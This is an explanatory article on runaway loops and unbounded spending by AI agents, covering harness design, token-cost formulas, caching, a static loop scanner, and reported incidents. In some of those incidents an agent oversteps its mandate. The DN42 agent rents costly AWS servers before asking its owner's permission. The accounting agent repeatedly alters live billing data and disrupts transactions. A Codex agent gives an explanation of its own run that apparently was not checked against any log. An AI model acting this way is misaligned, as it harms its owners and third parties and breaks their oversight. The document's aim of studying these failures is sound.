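# Runaway loops and unbounded spending by AI agents

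## How an AI agent runs and what each step costs

AI agents are programs that work through a task in many steps, with a language model choosing each action, such as searching the web, editing a file, running a command, or calling a paid service. Sometimes an agent repeats an action, or starts one subtask after another, and nothing stops it. Such a runaway can leave the agent's owner with a large bill or a blocked account, and it can overload the services the agent calls. This failure arises from how agents normally work, particularly because the model usually decides when the run ends and later steps usually cost more than earlier ones.

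### The cycle of model and harness

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or search the web itself. Ordinary code around the model, which engineers call the harness, does those things for it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the process in *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers. The harness sends the model the user's task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The harness runs the tool and sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result. The model then answers with another tool call or with plain text. One pass through this cycle is a step.

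In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model first requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. Next, the model requests the contents of two files. It then requests an edit and a second test run, and all three tests pass. The model's fourth response tells the user that the bug is fixed and contains no tool call, so the harness stops.

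The harness in this example checks a label on each response, not whether the bug is fixed. As long as the label is "tool_use", it runs the tool and calls the model again. Any other label ends the cycle, including the labels for a refusal and for a response that hit its length limit, but the cycle usually ends with a response that contains no tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows the same rule. So the model's output normally determines when the run ends.

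Letting the model's output determine when the loop ends is useful because nobody knows in advance whether fixing a bug will take four steps or four hundred, and a harness that stopped at ten would abandon a lot of useful work. Programmers can add a limit on steps or spending, but Anthropic's kit for building agents sets neither by default. Some harnesses have no limit anywhere in the loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints the code of one from an open-source project. That harness calls the model, appends any web-search request to the history, and repeats until the model's output contains no tool request, which is the loop's only stopping condition.

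Part of the cycle may also run on the provider's servers. When a Claude model uses Anthropic's web search, Anthropic's servers run the searches and return the results to the model without involving the customer's code. This inner loop has an iteration limit. When the loop reaches that limit, the server returns a paused response, which the customer's harness can send back to continue the work.

### Tokens, prices and the growing history

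Providers measure text in tokens. One token is about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Bills separate input, which is everything the harness sends, from output, which is everything the model generates. OpenAI and Anthropic both apply a separate rate to each category of tokens and add up the results. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Platform* listed Claude Fable 5.2, the company's top general-release model for technical work, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The previous version cost $10 and $50, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

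Input generally makes up most of an agent's bill, even though output costs five times as much per token, because the harness sends the same input again and again. A model keeps no memory of a conversation between calls, so the eleventh request has to include the text of the first ten steps if the response is to take account of them. Engineers call all the text sent for one response the context. Codex sends the full history every time, partly so that OpenAI's servers don't have to store conversations for customers who want nothing retained.

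This makes the total input easy to calculate. Let the context at the first step be c tokens, and let each step add g tokens, made up of the model's reply and the tool's result. The first request contains c tokens, the second c + g, the third c + 2g, and request number k contains c + (k − 1)g. Over N steps the starting context goes out N times. The additions go out 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1) times in all, which comes to N(N − 1)/2. The total input is therefore

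**N·c + g·N(N − 1)/2**

The first term grows in proportion to N, the number of steps. The second grows roughly with N², so doubling N nearly quadruples it. In a long run, the second term makes up almost all of the total.

Realistic values are c = 10,000 tokens for the starting context and g = 2,000 tokens added per step. The research agents in *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) had 10,000 tokens of standing instructions, and Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens. With these values, 100 steps use 1.0 million tokens for the starting context and 9.9 million for the accumulated history, or 10.9 million in total. Running four times as many steps uses 4.0 million and 159.6 million, or 163.6 million in total, which is about 15 times as many tokens.

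At Fable 5.2's full input price, the hundred-step run costs $87.20 and the four-hundred-step run costs $1,308.80. The first step costs 8 cents, the hundredth $1.66 and the four-hundredth $6.46, though the later steps may be no harder than the first. Output costs far less. At 500 tokens per step, four hundred steps of output cost $8.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 programming problems from real software projects. On average, the agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single question about code, and about 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. Input tokens made up most of the cost, even with the discounts described below.

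Real runs are less regular than the formula because g varies. Anthropic estimates that the PDF of a research paper is about 125,000 tokens. An agent that reads one in the first step of a hundred-step run sends it 99 more times, which adds 12.4 million tokens, more than the rest of the run combined. This is one reason nobody can quote a firm price beforehand. Bai and colleagues found that two runs of the same task could differ up to thirtyfold in tokens, although the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. *TokenCast* (2026) addresses this problem with a forecast that it updates during the run, as calls finish and the context grows.

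Agents can also run up charges for web searches and rented computers, on top of tokens. Anthropic charges $10 per thousand web searches, so four hundred searches add only $4. Rented computers can cost far more. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimated the costs of ten kinds of agent at public cloud prices. For an agent that ran machine-learning experiments, the machines it worked on accounted for over 99% of the cost.

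### What changes the result

The formula gives the number of tokens, but their cost depends on the provider's terms and the harness's design. The table shows the input cost of the same two runs, priced in several ways. GPT-6 Astra is an OpenAI model from September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since succeeded it.

| Terms | 100 steps | 400 steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, full price | $87.20 | $1,308.80 | 15 times |
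| Fable 5.2, cache works at every step | $4.22 | $40.64 | 9.6 times |
| Fable 5.2, full price, history cut back to 10,000 tokens every 100 steps | $87.20 | $348.80 | 4 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, no caching | $109.00 | $3,085.88 | 28 times |

Caching makes the largest difference to cost. The provider stores its computation on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. This works well for agents because new text normally goes at the end of their history. With Fable 5.2, reading from the cache costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal input price, and writing to it costs $10 per million. The figures in the table apply when each step writes only its new tokens to the cache and reads all the older ones from it.

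The saving from caching depends on the provider and the harness. Lumer and colleagues tested four older models from three providers on web research tasks, and the best caching method for each model cut costs by 41% to 80%. Chang and colleagues saw up to 99% of input come from the cache in an agent that only appended to its history, and 1% or less in one that rearranged its context at each step. A timestamp near the top of the instructions or a change in the order of the tool list will prevent a cache match. Codex had a bug that changed the tool order for a while when it began to support tools from outside servers.

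The cost of a step also depends on how long the agent has waited since the previous one, because Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes. Step 400 of the example costs about 18 cents if its history is still in the cache. If the cache has expired, storing the whole context again costs $8.08. An agent that checks on a slow job every ten minutes can therefore cost far more per check than one that checks every minute. For such cases, Anthropic sells a one-hour cache that costs more to write to.

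Bolin writes that with cache hits the cost of running the model becomes linear in the length of the conversation. That holds for the provider's computation, but part of the customer's bill still grows with the square of the length, because the provider charges for the cached tokens every time it reads them. Caching reduces that part by a factor of forty, but the reads still make up $32.56 of the $40.64 bill for the four-hundred-step run.

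Some models, however, cost more per token when the prompt is long. OpenAI's page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists double the input rate for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, and the higher rate applies to the entire prompt, not just the excess. The example run exceeds that threshold at step 133, which is why its cost rises 28-fold in the table. Anthropic's small model, Haiku 5.5, costs five times as much per token once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. Fable 5.2 has a single rate regardless of prompt length.

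Every model has a maximum context length, which is one million tokens on Anthropic's platform. The example run would reach it at step 496. The harness can then stop, drop the oldest text, or replace the history with something shorter. If it keeps the context full by dropping old text, each further step costs the same, so the total cost grows linearly. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026), a study of ways to exhaust the token budgets of automated scam operations, reports measurements from a fifty-round run with a maximum of 32,768 tokens. The run used fewer than 7,000 tokens in its first five rounds. Every call hit the maximum from round 15 on, and those last 36 rounds account for nearly nine tenths of the run's 1.33 million tokens.

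Spending that grows linearly with the number of steps can still grow quickly. Each step with a full context on Fable 5.2 costs $8 without caching, and dropping text from the front of the prompt tends to defeat the cache because the prompt no longer begins the same way.

Most harnesses for long tasks shorten the history instead, which is known as compaction. Codex originally relied on the user to start it, but now compacts automatically when the context passes a set size. Anthropic's kit does so as the context nears its maximum. With compaction, four stretches of a hundred steps cost four times as much as one, as the third row of the table shows. The three calls that produce the summaries would add about $5. Other designs never build up a full history. The coordinating model in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) receives the original question, a plan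 and a brief record of each completed action. This makes g in the formula small. With 200 tokens per step instead of 2,000, four hundred steps use about 20 million tokens instead of 163.6 million.

Shortening the context can remove instructions or facts the model still needs. It also removes a limit on how long the agent runs. A simple harness stops when the context fills up, but with automatic compaction the context never fills, so the agent can continue for as long as the model keeps requesting tools and the account has funds.

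## What counts as a runaway

A runaway is repeated or multiplying costly activity that no effective bound stops and that the agent's owner would not have approved. The owner is whoever starts the agent and pays for what it does. A missing limit is a hazard rather than a runaway, because an agent that could run forever usually stops on its own. For example, the harness without limits in Hou and colleagues' study of infinite agentic loops normally stops once the model has an answer.

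Suppose a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests that need a software package, but the server that supplies the package is down. The agent tries to install it, gets an error, and keeps trying slightly different commands that produce the same error while the user sleeps. At one step every 30 seconds, it reaches step 400 in three hours and twenty minutes. By then it has cost as much as the 400-step run priced earlier, which used $1,308.80 of input without caching. This is a clear case of a runaway. Each part of the definition excludes some other kind of problem.

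### The parts of the definition

The activity needs a feedback path, through which the result of one step triggers another step of the same kind. In the example, the error message goes into the context, and the model responds with another install command. A longer path can pass through several programs, as when an agent edits a file, the edit starts an automatic check, and any problem the check reports starts the agent again.

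Without such a route, an agent can still waste a lot of money, for example by buying the wrong $5,000 dataset once. An approval step would prevent that purchase, but a loop detector wouldn't, because there is no loop. Theft also falls outside the definition. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a three-person agency that normally paid $10 to $15 a month to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Attackers got hold of its access keys and ran up $14,000 in charges on Claude models in a single day. The agency hadn't approved the spending, but this wasn't a runaway because the agency's own software didn't trigger the calls.

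To count as a runaway, repetition also has to cause harm, such as lost money, a blocked account or slower service for other people. An agent that checks a folder on its owner's laptop every minute, using a small model on the same laptop, can run for years without hurting anyone. Spending that is low now can still become harmful if it is growing. A loop that makes a 1-cent call every five seconds costs $172.80 a day. If each call leads to two more, the twentieth round has 524,288 calls, and the total cost by then is $10,485.75.

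An effective bound is a limit that covers the whole feedback path and stops it whatever the model decides. For example, a harness can bound the stuck test-fixing agent by stopping it after 50 model calls. The agent then wastes $23.60 of input at full price, and its owner finds a failed job in the morning. An instruction to give up after ten attempts is not an effective bound, because the model may lose count or disregard it. An email warning that spending has passed $100 is not one either if the agent keeps running after it is sent.

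Some limits cover only part of a loop. Anthropic's web searches have an iteration limit, but a harness that automatically returns the paused response restarts them. A fifty-step limit on one run does little to cap the total number of steps if a scheduler starts a new run whenever the old one ends.

Every run ends eventually, even if only because the bank declines the card, the account runs out of money, or somebody notices. So the height of a limit matters as well as its coverage. A limit is effective in practice only if the owner could accept the loss it allows. A provider's ceiling of $200,000 a month would eventually stop a loop on an account that normally spends $50, but it is too high to be an effective limit for that account.

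Whether the owner would have approved is the hardest part to check, because nobody made that decision at the time. Hindsight also distorts the judgment, since the same 400-step run looks like persistence if it finally fixes the bug and like a runaway if it doesn't. A fairer test is to imagine showing the owner the log partway through, with the spending so far and the last twenty results, and asking whether the agent should continue. If those results were twenty identical installation errors, the owner would say no. In reported incidents the evidence is usually less direct, such as a budget the owner had set beforehand or how quickly the owner stopped the agent on seeing the bill.

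### Infinite loops, slow progress and large bills

In an ordinary infinite loop, a mistake in the code makes the computer repeat the same instructions because the condition that would end the repetition never comes true. Each pass generally takes about the same amount of computing, and the programmer can eventually find the faulty line. An agent runaway may have no faulty line, because the harness may be doing what its programmer intended, which is to call the model again whenever the model requests a tool. The steps differ in wording, any of them could be the last, and they get more expensive as the history grows. Badly written code can also start a paid agent inside an ordinary infinite loop. This counts as a runaway too, because the definition doesn't depend on where the mistake lies.

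Slow progress can look like a runaway from the outside. An agent that has run a set of tests 200 times may be stuck, or it may have reduced the number of failures from 90 to 4. The owner can tell which by tracking the number of failing tests rather than the number of steps. Research and writing tasks often have no such measure, so the owner may have to read the work to judge its progress.

A large bill is weak evidence of a runaway by itself. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Fortune (2026), which presents this as part of a wider pattern of employees following orders to adopt AI. Many separate tasks, all encouraged by the employer, can use up a budget that way. An unusually expensive run isn't conclusive either. Token use varies so much between runs of the same task that a run costing ten times as much as yesterday's may just have taken a longer route.

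### Why counting works where prediction fails

No method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, so we can't always find out before an agent starts whether it will. This is known as the halting problem, and the result goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a tester could take any program and correctly answer either "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then write a program that runs the tester on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The tester would be wrong about this program whatever it answered, so no such tester can exist. But anyone can make any program stop by counting its steps and cutting it off at a chosen number, which doesn't require predicting or understanding what the program does.

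A step counter treats useful and useless steps alike. A limit of 400 cuts off a run that would have succeeded at step 401, so whoever picks the limit has to accept losing some good work. Stopping the run may also not stop the charges. If an agent rents a server at step 12 and the harness stops the run at step 50, the server keeps costing money until someone shuts it down.

Even a perfect test of whether a program halts would be of limited use for identifying runaways. An agent that watches a mailbox is supposed to run indefinitely, while a loop that spends $50,000 before ending by itself is still a runaway.

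### Steinberger's hundred agents

Peter Steinberger, the Austrian developer who created the open-source project OpenClaw, joined OpenAI in February 2026. In May he posted a screenshot of his usage dashboard. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that he used $1,305,088.81 worth of tokens over 30 days, with 603 billion tokens spread across 7.6 million requests. A team of three was running roughly 100 instances of Codex, and OpenAI covered the cost. On average, a request used about 79,000 tokens and cost 17 cents, and each agent made one every 34 seconds around the clock.

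The setup has many possible feedback paths because one agent's output can become another's work. According to The Decoder's *For $1.3 million a month, OpenClaw founder Peter Steinberger*, some of the agents write fixes and open pull requests (proposed code changes). Others review pull requests, search for security holes, and report when a change has made performance worse. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes the setup as development without budget constraints.

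Steinberger's spending still wasn't a runaway, because he intended it. He wrote that he was trying to find out how people would build software if tokens didn't matter, and he published the bill himself. If a small firm had meant to run one agent for an afternoon and found a hundred agents and the same bill a month later, that would have been a runaway.

Approving the total also doesn't mean approving everything in it. Each agent cost about $435 a day on average. At that rate, an agent that spent a week repeating the same work without progress would have added about $3,000, or 0.2% of the bill, and no one could have detected this from the dashboard total. Pike's *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* lists the risk of wasteful work going unnoticed among the drawbacks of running agents in the cloud.

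Pike also repeats a joke Steinberger made at a conference, that he used to be short of tokens and fixed this by joining OpenAI. Steinberger wanted the work and OpenAI paid for it, so the run counts as approved only because both accepted it.

### The $500 million month

The largest figure in circulation, half a billion dollars, comes from one sentence in Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (28 May 2026). An AI consultant told Axios that a client had run up that bill within a month, having set no cap on how much its employees could use Claude. Axios named neither the consultant nor the client.

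Five days later, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeated the story and added that the client had spent the money "accidentally". By 18 June, Fortune had also reported it, citing the consultant who spoke to Axios. All three articles rely on that consultant's account of the client's bill.

The amount is possible but hard to imagine. It is 383 times Steinberger's bill, so reaching it would take about 38,000 agents working at the pace of his. A company with 100,000 employees would have to spend $5,000 on each of them. Either way, the company would have spent about $17 million a day for a month before anyone stopped it. Although a reputable outlet printed the figure, it is a rumour because there is no name, invoice or second witness to support it.

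Even if the figure is right, the story illustrates uncapped spending, not a runaway. It has a missing limit and, in the second telling, an owner who didn't mean to spend the money, but it has no feedback path. Employees can run up a very large bill just by using Claude heavily, each for their own reasons. Some of their agents may have been looping, but nothing in the consultant's remark suggests it. People who cite the story as an example of an agent out of control are adding something that Axios didn't report.

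### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a network that hobbyists run to practise with the technology behind the internet's main routes. On 9 May 2026, an account named JertLinc3522 asked DN42's volunteers for help with registration. It said that it was an AI agent, that its user wanted "an index of the network", and that the user's AWS access key would expire the following week. The earliest report of what followed is *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), a blog post that DN42 participant Lan Tian published on 13 May.

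The volunteers told the agent to read the registration guide and to ask its owner for permission. It then submitted a pull request for hourly scans of the network from five powerful AWS servers, which it had already rented. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026) quotes the agent's reminder that the machines were "standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". Some of the volunteers then tried to waste the agent's tokens.

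After about a day the operator stopped the agent, complaining of "much charges on card". An email to the DN42 mailing list soon afterwards gave the AWS bill as $6,531.30 and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. The operator later said AWS had reduced the charge to $1,894.

The scan could never have worked, because the block in the proposal contains 2^120 addresses, or about 10^36. Five servers sending 20 gigabits per second each could probe perhaps 150 million addresses a second, so one pass would take more than 10^20 years. Such a scan would still halt in Turing's sense, and every probe would make progress by reaching an untried address.

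The evidence for all this is better than for the $500 million month, but it has gaps. Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, checked the records and found that the original request requires a sign-in and the donation email is missing from the public archive. Lan Tian's post gives the bill as $6,531.30 in one place and $6,531.10 in another. The amount comes from the operator, who was asking strangers for money at the time, and one participant in DN42's chat had suspected a scam on the first day. The bankruptcy claim in the post's title also looks like a joke, because the operator announced plans for a smaller agent when stopping this one.

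If the account is accurate, the operator hadn't approved the spending and had no effective limit on it. Kelly notes that the public record doesn't show whether the operator had set up any budget alerts, but an alert wouldn't have capped the spending. By Lan Tian's account, the charges on the card drew the operator's attention. The key's expiry would have stopped the agent from renting more machines after a week, but those already running would have stayed on. By the time the key expired, spending at the same rate would have reached about $45,700.

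It is doubtful that this case involves a feedback path. By the agent's own account, it made one bad decision and rented five servers, which then sat idle while charges accrued. The bill grew with time alone, and no step triggered another, so the purchase was wasteful and very foolish but not a runaway.

Kelly reports that the operator later gave a different explanation. The agent had repeatedly deployed the same CloudFormation template, a file that lists cloud resources for AWS to create together, and each deployment duplicated servers, load balancers and other services. This version is more consistent with the size of the bill. To reach $6,531 in 24 hours, five servers would have to cost about $54 an hour each, and AWS rents general-purpose machines with that much bandwidth for a few dollars an hour. Traffic charges could account for some of the gap. But *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS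 to Scan a Hobby Network* also quotes another participant who wrote of thirty servers, not five.

The explanation leaves out why the agent deployed the template again, so repeated deployment is still not quite a feedback path. If each deployment failed or looked incomplete, and that result prompted the next attempt, the DN42 case was a runaway in the full sense. If the agent was following a series of changes to its plan and neglected to delete the old machines, the case was an expensive failure to clean up. The agent's log would show which of these happened. A runaway is more likely based on the operator's account alone.

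## Retrying without progress

If each failed deployment prompted the next one, the DN42 agent was in a retry loop. In such a loop, an action fails, the agent tries it again in some form, and nothing counts the attempts. This is probably the most common kind of runaway, and it is hard to rule out because retrying is usually the right thing to do.

### How retries become a loop

Computer services often fail briefly. A server is busy or a connection drops, and the same request succeeds a second later. Programmers therefore write code that retries failed requests, normally with a maximum number of attempts and a wait that gets longer after each one. A program that waits one second after the first failure, and doubles the wait each time after that, makes only 12 attempts in its first hour.

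A small number of attempts is enough because repeated failure is itself evidence. Let q be the share of faults that are permanent, and let p be the chance that one attempt gets past a temporary fault. After n failures in a row, the probability that the fault is permanent is

**q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n)**

If there is a 10% chance that an action can never succeed, and each attempt otherwise has a 50% chance of working, then the probability that it can never succeed rises to 78% after five failures and 99% after ten. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. They aren't during a long outage, so the waits between attempts should get longer.

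In an agent, the model usually decides whether to retry, and there may be no limit on retries and no wait between them. Suppose an agent has to upload a report to a server, but its password has expired. The harness runs the upload command and returns the error "access denied" to the model. The model requests the same upload with the address written differently, and gets the same error. It then tries another upload program, renames the file, tests the connection (which works), and goes back to the first command. Each request is a reasonable response to the previous result, and the harness runs them all, but no upload can succeed until somebody renews the password.

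Variations between attempts make retries harder to count. A harness that looked for identical commands would flag nothing until the model repeated the first one. The variations also weaken the argument for giving up early, because each might work around a different cause of the failure. An agent that abandoned every bug after ten failed attempts would fix few of the hard ones.

Retries can also multiply when several layers of software each retry failed requests. If the code that sends a request tries three times, and the tool that calls it also tries three times, one tool call from the model can produce nine requests. The model receives a single error message, but the owner pays for all nine requests if the service charges for failed ones.

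### The accounting agent

In September 2026, Mandiant, Google's security-investigation business, disclosed in *AI risk and resilience* (2026) that an agent had spent about $50,000 in under an hour. Churchill (2026) retells the case in detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. An unnamed global financial-services provider had given the agent the job of reconciling anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent could read and change the company's internal billing databases directly.

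The agent called a formatting tool to handle a record with a corrupted null value, and the tool failed. A null marks a missing value in a database, and software that expects a number or a date often fails when it encounters one. The agent then repeatedly tried to force a correction, making another burst of paid calls each time. It had made more than 15,000 calls and disrupted live business transactions before anyone caught the problem.

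This fits every part of the definition of a runaway. Each failed correction led to another attempt, no limit stopped the agent in time, and no owner would knowingly pay $50,000 to repair one record.

The calls cost about $3.33 each. Since the loop lasted less than an hour, it made at least 250 calls per minute and cost at least $833 per minute. Steinberger's hundred agents together cost about $30 per minute.

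More than four calls a second is too fast for one agent that waits for each result before choosing its next action. Steinberger's agents each made a request every 34 seconds, so it would take about 140 of them to make 250 calls a minute. Either many copies of the accounting agent were running at once, or each of its steps sent many paid requests. Churchill's description of bursts fits the second explanation better.

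The price per call is also high, at $3.33, or about 20 times the average for Steinberger's requests. That would pay for about 417,000 input tokens on Fable 5.2 at full price, so the calls must have included very long histories, used a more expensive model, or gone to some other expensive service. Ordinary model calls could produce the reported figures. If 38 copies of the 400-step run priced earlier ran in parallel at one step every nine seconds, they would make 15,200 calls in an hour and cost about $50,000. Churchill does not name the model or the service that charged for the calls.

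At this speed, a warning message would have been little use. If someone had taken ten minutes to respond, the agent would have spent another $8,330. Churchill argues for a limit that the software checks before each paid call, and gives 200 calls as an example. The agent would have reached that limit in 48 seconds, after spending about $670.

Churchill also claims that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the problem, because nobody attacked the agent. That may be true of tests that only imitate attackers, but a tester who put a damaged record into a copy of the ledger might well have seen the loop start. Churchill's argument about access is stronger. If the agent had only been able to propose corrections for a person to apply, it would still have wasted money, but it couldn't have altered live data.

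All the published accounts go back to Mandiant. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on the findings on 16 September. Churchill's article followed five days later, citing Pogorelec's and adding no figures about the incident. Mandiant investigates security breaches for companies, so its staff may have seen the logs and the invoice. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, and recommends a Google Cloud product among its defences against a different incident. Mandiant normally keeps victims anonymous, and identifies those in other case studies only as a software provider or a healthcare organisation. The case is much better supported than the $500 million month, but outsiders can't check the amount.

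### Searching code for loops without limits

Hou and colleagues searched source code for other agents that could run up a bill like this company's. Their scanner, IAL-Scan, reads a program without running it and looks for "infinite agentic loops", which are feedback paths that can repeat costly actions without an effective limit.

Searching for the commands that programmers use to write loops can miss some loops. Many agents are built on a framework, a library of ready-made parts, and the loop may exist only in how the programmer has connected those parts. In the LangGraph framework, for instance, a programmer can declare that the model leads to a tool and that the tool leads back to the model, and the framework then does the repeating. IAL-Scan includes descriptions of eight frameworks so that it can recognise such connections.

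The scanner starts by listing the places where a program calls a model, runs a tool, adds to the history, decides whether to continue, or sets a limit. From this list it builds a graph, in which arrows connect each action to whatever can follow it. A loop appears as a set of points where you can follow the arrows from any point to any other and back again. IAL-Scan then checks three things about each loop:

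- whether the agent can reach it from its normal starting point
- whether it contains a costly action or makes the stored history grow
- whether a limit covers the whole of it

An exit condition that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, and neither does a cap on an inner agent that an outer loop can restart.

Hou and colleagues ran the scanner, IAL-Scan, on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. It found 340 suspicious loops in 264 of the projects, which contained 33.4 million lines of Python in total. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then removed loops that seemed to have a limit or that belonged to test code, which left 74. Two of the researchers checked each one by hand, and the team confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six loops had limits that the scanner hadn't connected to them. One relied on a default maximum of three iterations.

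| Pattern | Confirmed failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls that continue until the model stops requesting them | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflows that lead back to an earlier stage | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Running, delegating to or evaluating an agent in a way that starts it again | 5 | 4 |

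Retries are the largest group by one case, but conversations between agents occur in more projects. The researchers also recorded causes, often several for the same loop. Retries controlled by a tool's result contributed to 28 failures, reliance on the model to stop contributed to 26, and a missing exit contributed to 23. In 19 cases, the stored history or other data grew as the loop ran. All 68 loops lacked a strong limit because the researchers confirmed only loops without one.

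The open-source project LiteRAG contains a simple example. One part of the program asks a model for a plan, using two nested loops that both run while a variable called "success" is false. The inner loop calls the model and tries to convert the reply into a form the program can use. If the conversion fails, the code discards the error and calls the model again. If it succeeds, "success" becomes true and the inner loop ends. But if the plan is rejected, "success" is set back to false and the outer loop returns to the same model call. The loops end only when a plan converts properly and is not rejected.

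In this case the model fails and ordinary code decides to try again, the reverse of the upload example. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, each attempt on Fable 5.2 costs 10 cents without caching. At one attempt every five seconds, the loop costs $72 an hour.

Code that keeps asking a model for a plan until it gets an acceptable one, with no limit on retries, can work well for a long time. If 95% of the model's replies are acceptable, the program needs 1.05 calls per plan on average, and the chance that the first five all fail is about 3 in 10 million, so tests are unlikely to reveal the missing limit. The loop becomes dangerous when something makes every reply unacceptable, such as an impossible request or a new version of the model that formats its answers differently.

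Hou and colleagues found a similar loop in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as an example for others to build on. When the model returns neither text nor a tool call, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history, but not the model's empty reply, and tries again. The program has no rule for stopping these retries. After fifty failures, the prompt would end with fifty copies of the same message.

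The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned. This isn't the proportion of agents that run away, because the researchers were looking for loops that could continue without limit, whether or not they had ever done so. They judged from the code, rather than from actual bills, that 65 of the 68 loops could exhaust a budget for model calls. Some of the 68 may never cause a runaway.

On the other hand, 68 is probably an undercount of the hazards. Hou and colleagues compared IAL-Scan with two other methods on the 264 projects where it had found something suspicious. Codex, with three minutes for each project, found 50 of the 68 failures, and GPT-5.5 found 23 when it read the files one at a time. IAL-Scan appears to have missed none only because the 68 were its own confirmed findings. When the researchers checked the other methods' extra alerts, they found seven more genuine failures. They didn't repeat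 the comparison on the remaining 6,285 projects.

GPT-5.5's filtering also varied between runs. Three runs on the same 340 suspicious loops kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. The 68 confirmed failures come from the first run, which may have discarded other genuine failures. The study did not cover companies' private code, such as the accounting agent's.

Code can also pass the scan with a limit too high to protect the owner. IAL-Scan treats a loop as covered if its limit comes from a configuration file, even though the owner may later set that limit to 10,000 steps. Hou and colleagues deliberately exclude cases where an agent makes no progress but nothing in the code shows it. If the agent with the expired password had a limit of 1,000 steps, its code would pass the scan, but it could still make 1,000 useless attempts.

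### Two loops outside the scanner's reach

Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, paid for a loop that probably involved no error. *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how he returned from two weeks in Europe to find that OpenAI was charging him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. About a hundred charges came to just under $500.

A software glitch erased Albergotti's chats in the Codex desktop app. After reinstalling the app, Albergotti asked Codex to revive an ambitious project, and the agent began reviewing the same data again and again. It was running on a computer that Albergotti could reach only remotely, and because of poor connections abroad, nobody was checking on it. The account mentions no failed action, so each review may have succeeded and led to another. An analysis of the code couldn't reveal this kind of loop, because useful agents also read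 data repeatedly.

Albergotti paid the bill and is a reliable source on it, but the cause is less certain. Codex's explanation was that the agent had taken its prompt, which Codex had written, "too literally". A model's explanation of an earlier run can be plausible without being based on what happened, and Albergotti doesn't report checking this one against a log.

The loop could keep going because Albergotti's account automatically bought another $5 of prepaid credit whenever the balance ran low, and Albergotti had never set a limit on these purchases. Without them, the agent would normally have had to stop once it used up the credit already in the account.

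In the other case, the faulty loop was in a program that an agent wrote for a user. *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code Generated by Google AI Studio*, the user's post on Google's developer forum, describes a program generated by Google AI Studio Build, which creates applications from a description. The program called Google's Gemini model in a loop whose exit condition was never met, and it had no circuit breaker, which is code that stops calling a service after repeated failures. The user ran the program unmodified around 9 June 2026, and it made many paid calls before the user could stop it.

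The user calls the resulting bill very high but gives no amount and doesn't include the faulty code in the post. The user was also asking for a refund, which is a reason for some caution. Still, the user gives a support case number and invites Google to check the account's logs, so Google could easily have exposed a false story.

IAL-Scan would not have found this loop because the program used Google's JavaScript package, and the scanner reads only Python. A programmer who reviewed the code before running it might have found it. A limit on the agent's steps would have made no difference, because the agent had finished writing the program before the loop began.

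## Subtasks, schedules and background jobs that multiply

A limit on an agent's steps covers only that agent's own work. Many agents can also start other agents, schedule jobs, or make changes that trigger other programs. One prompt can then lead to hundreds of runs, each of which looks cheap and normal by itself.

### How subtasks multiply

An agent can hand part of its task to a subagent, a second agent that has its own instructions and context and returns a short result. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends this for side tasks that would otherwise fill the main conversation with search results and logs.

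Delegation can save a lot of money because input grows with the square of a run's length. The 400-step run priced earlier used 163.6 million input tokens, but four subagents running 100 steps each would use 43.6 million in total.

That saving can vanish if the subagents delegate too. Suppose each task starts b others, each of those starts b more, and so on down to depth d, with the original task at depth 0. The total number of tasks is S = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d. Multiplying S by b removes the 1 from the front of this sum and adds b^(d+1) at the end, so bS − S = b^(d+1) − 1. Therefore

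**S = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1)**

If each task creates one subtask (b = 1), the tasks form a chain and the total is d + 1, where d is the number of levels below the first task. With nine subtasks per task and three levels, the total is 1 + 9 + 81 + 729 = 820.

| Children per task | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 63 |
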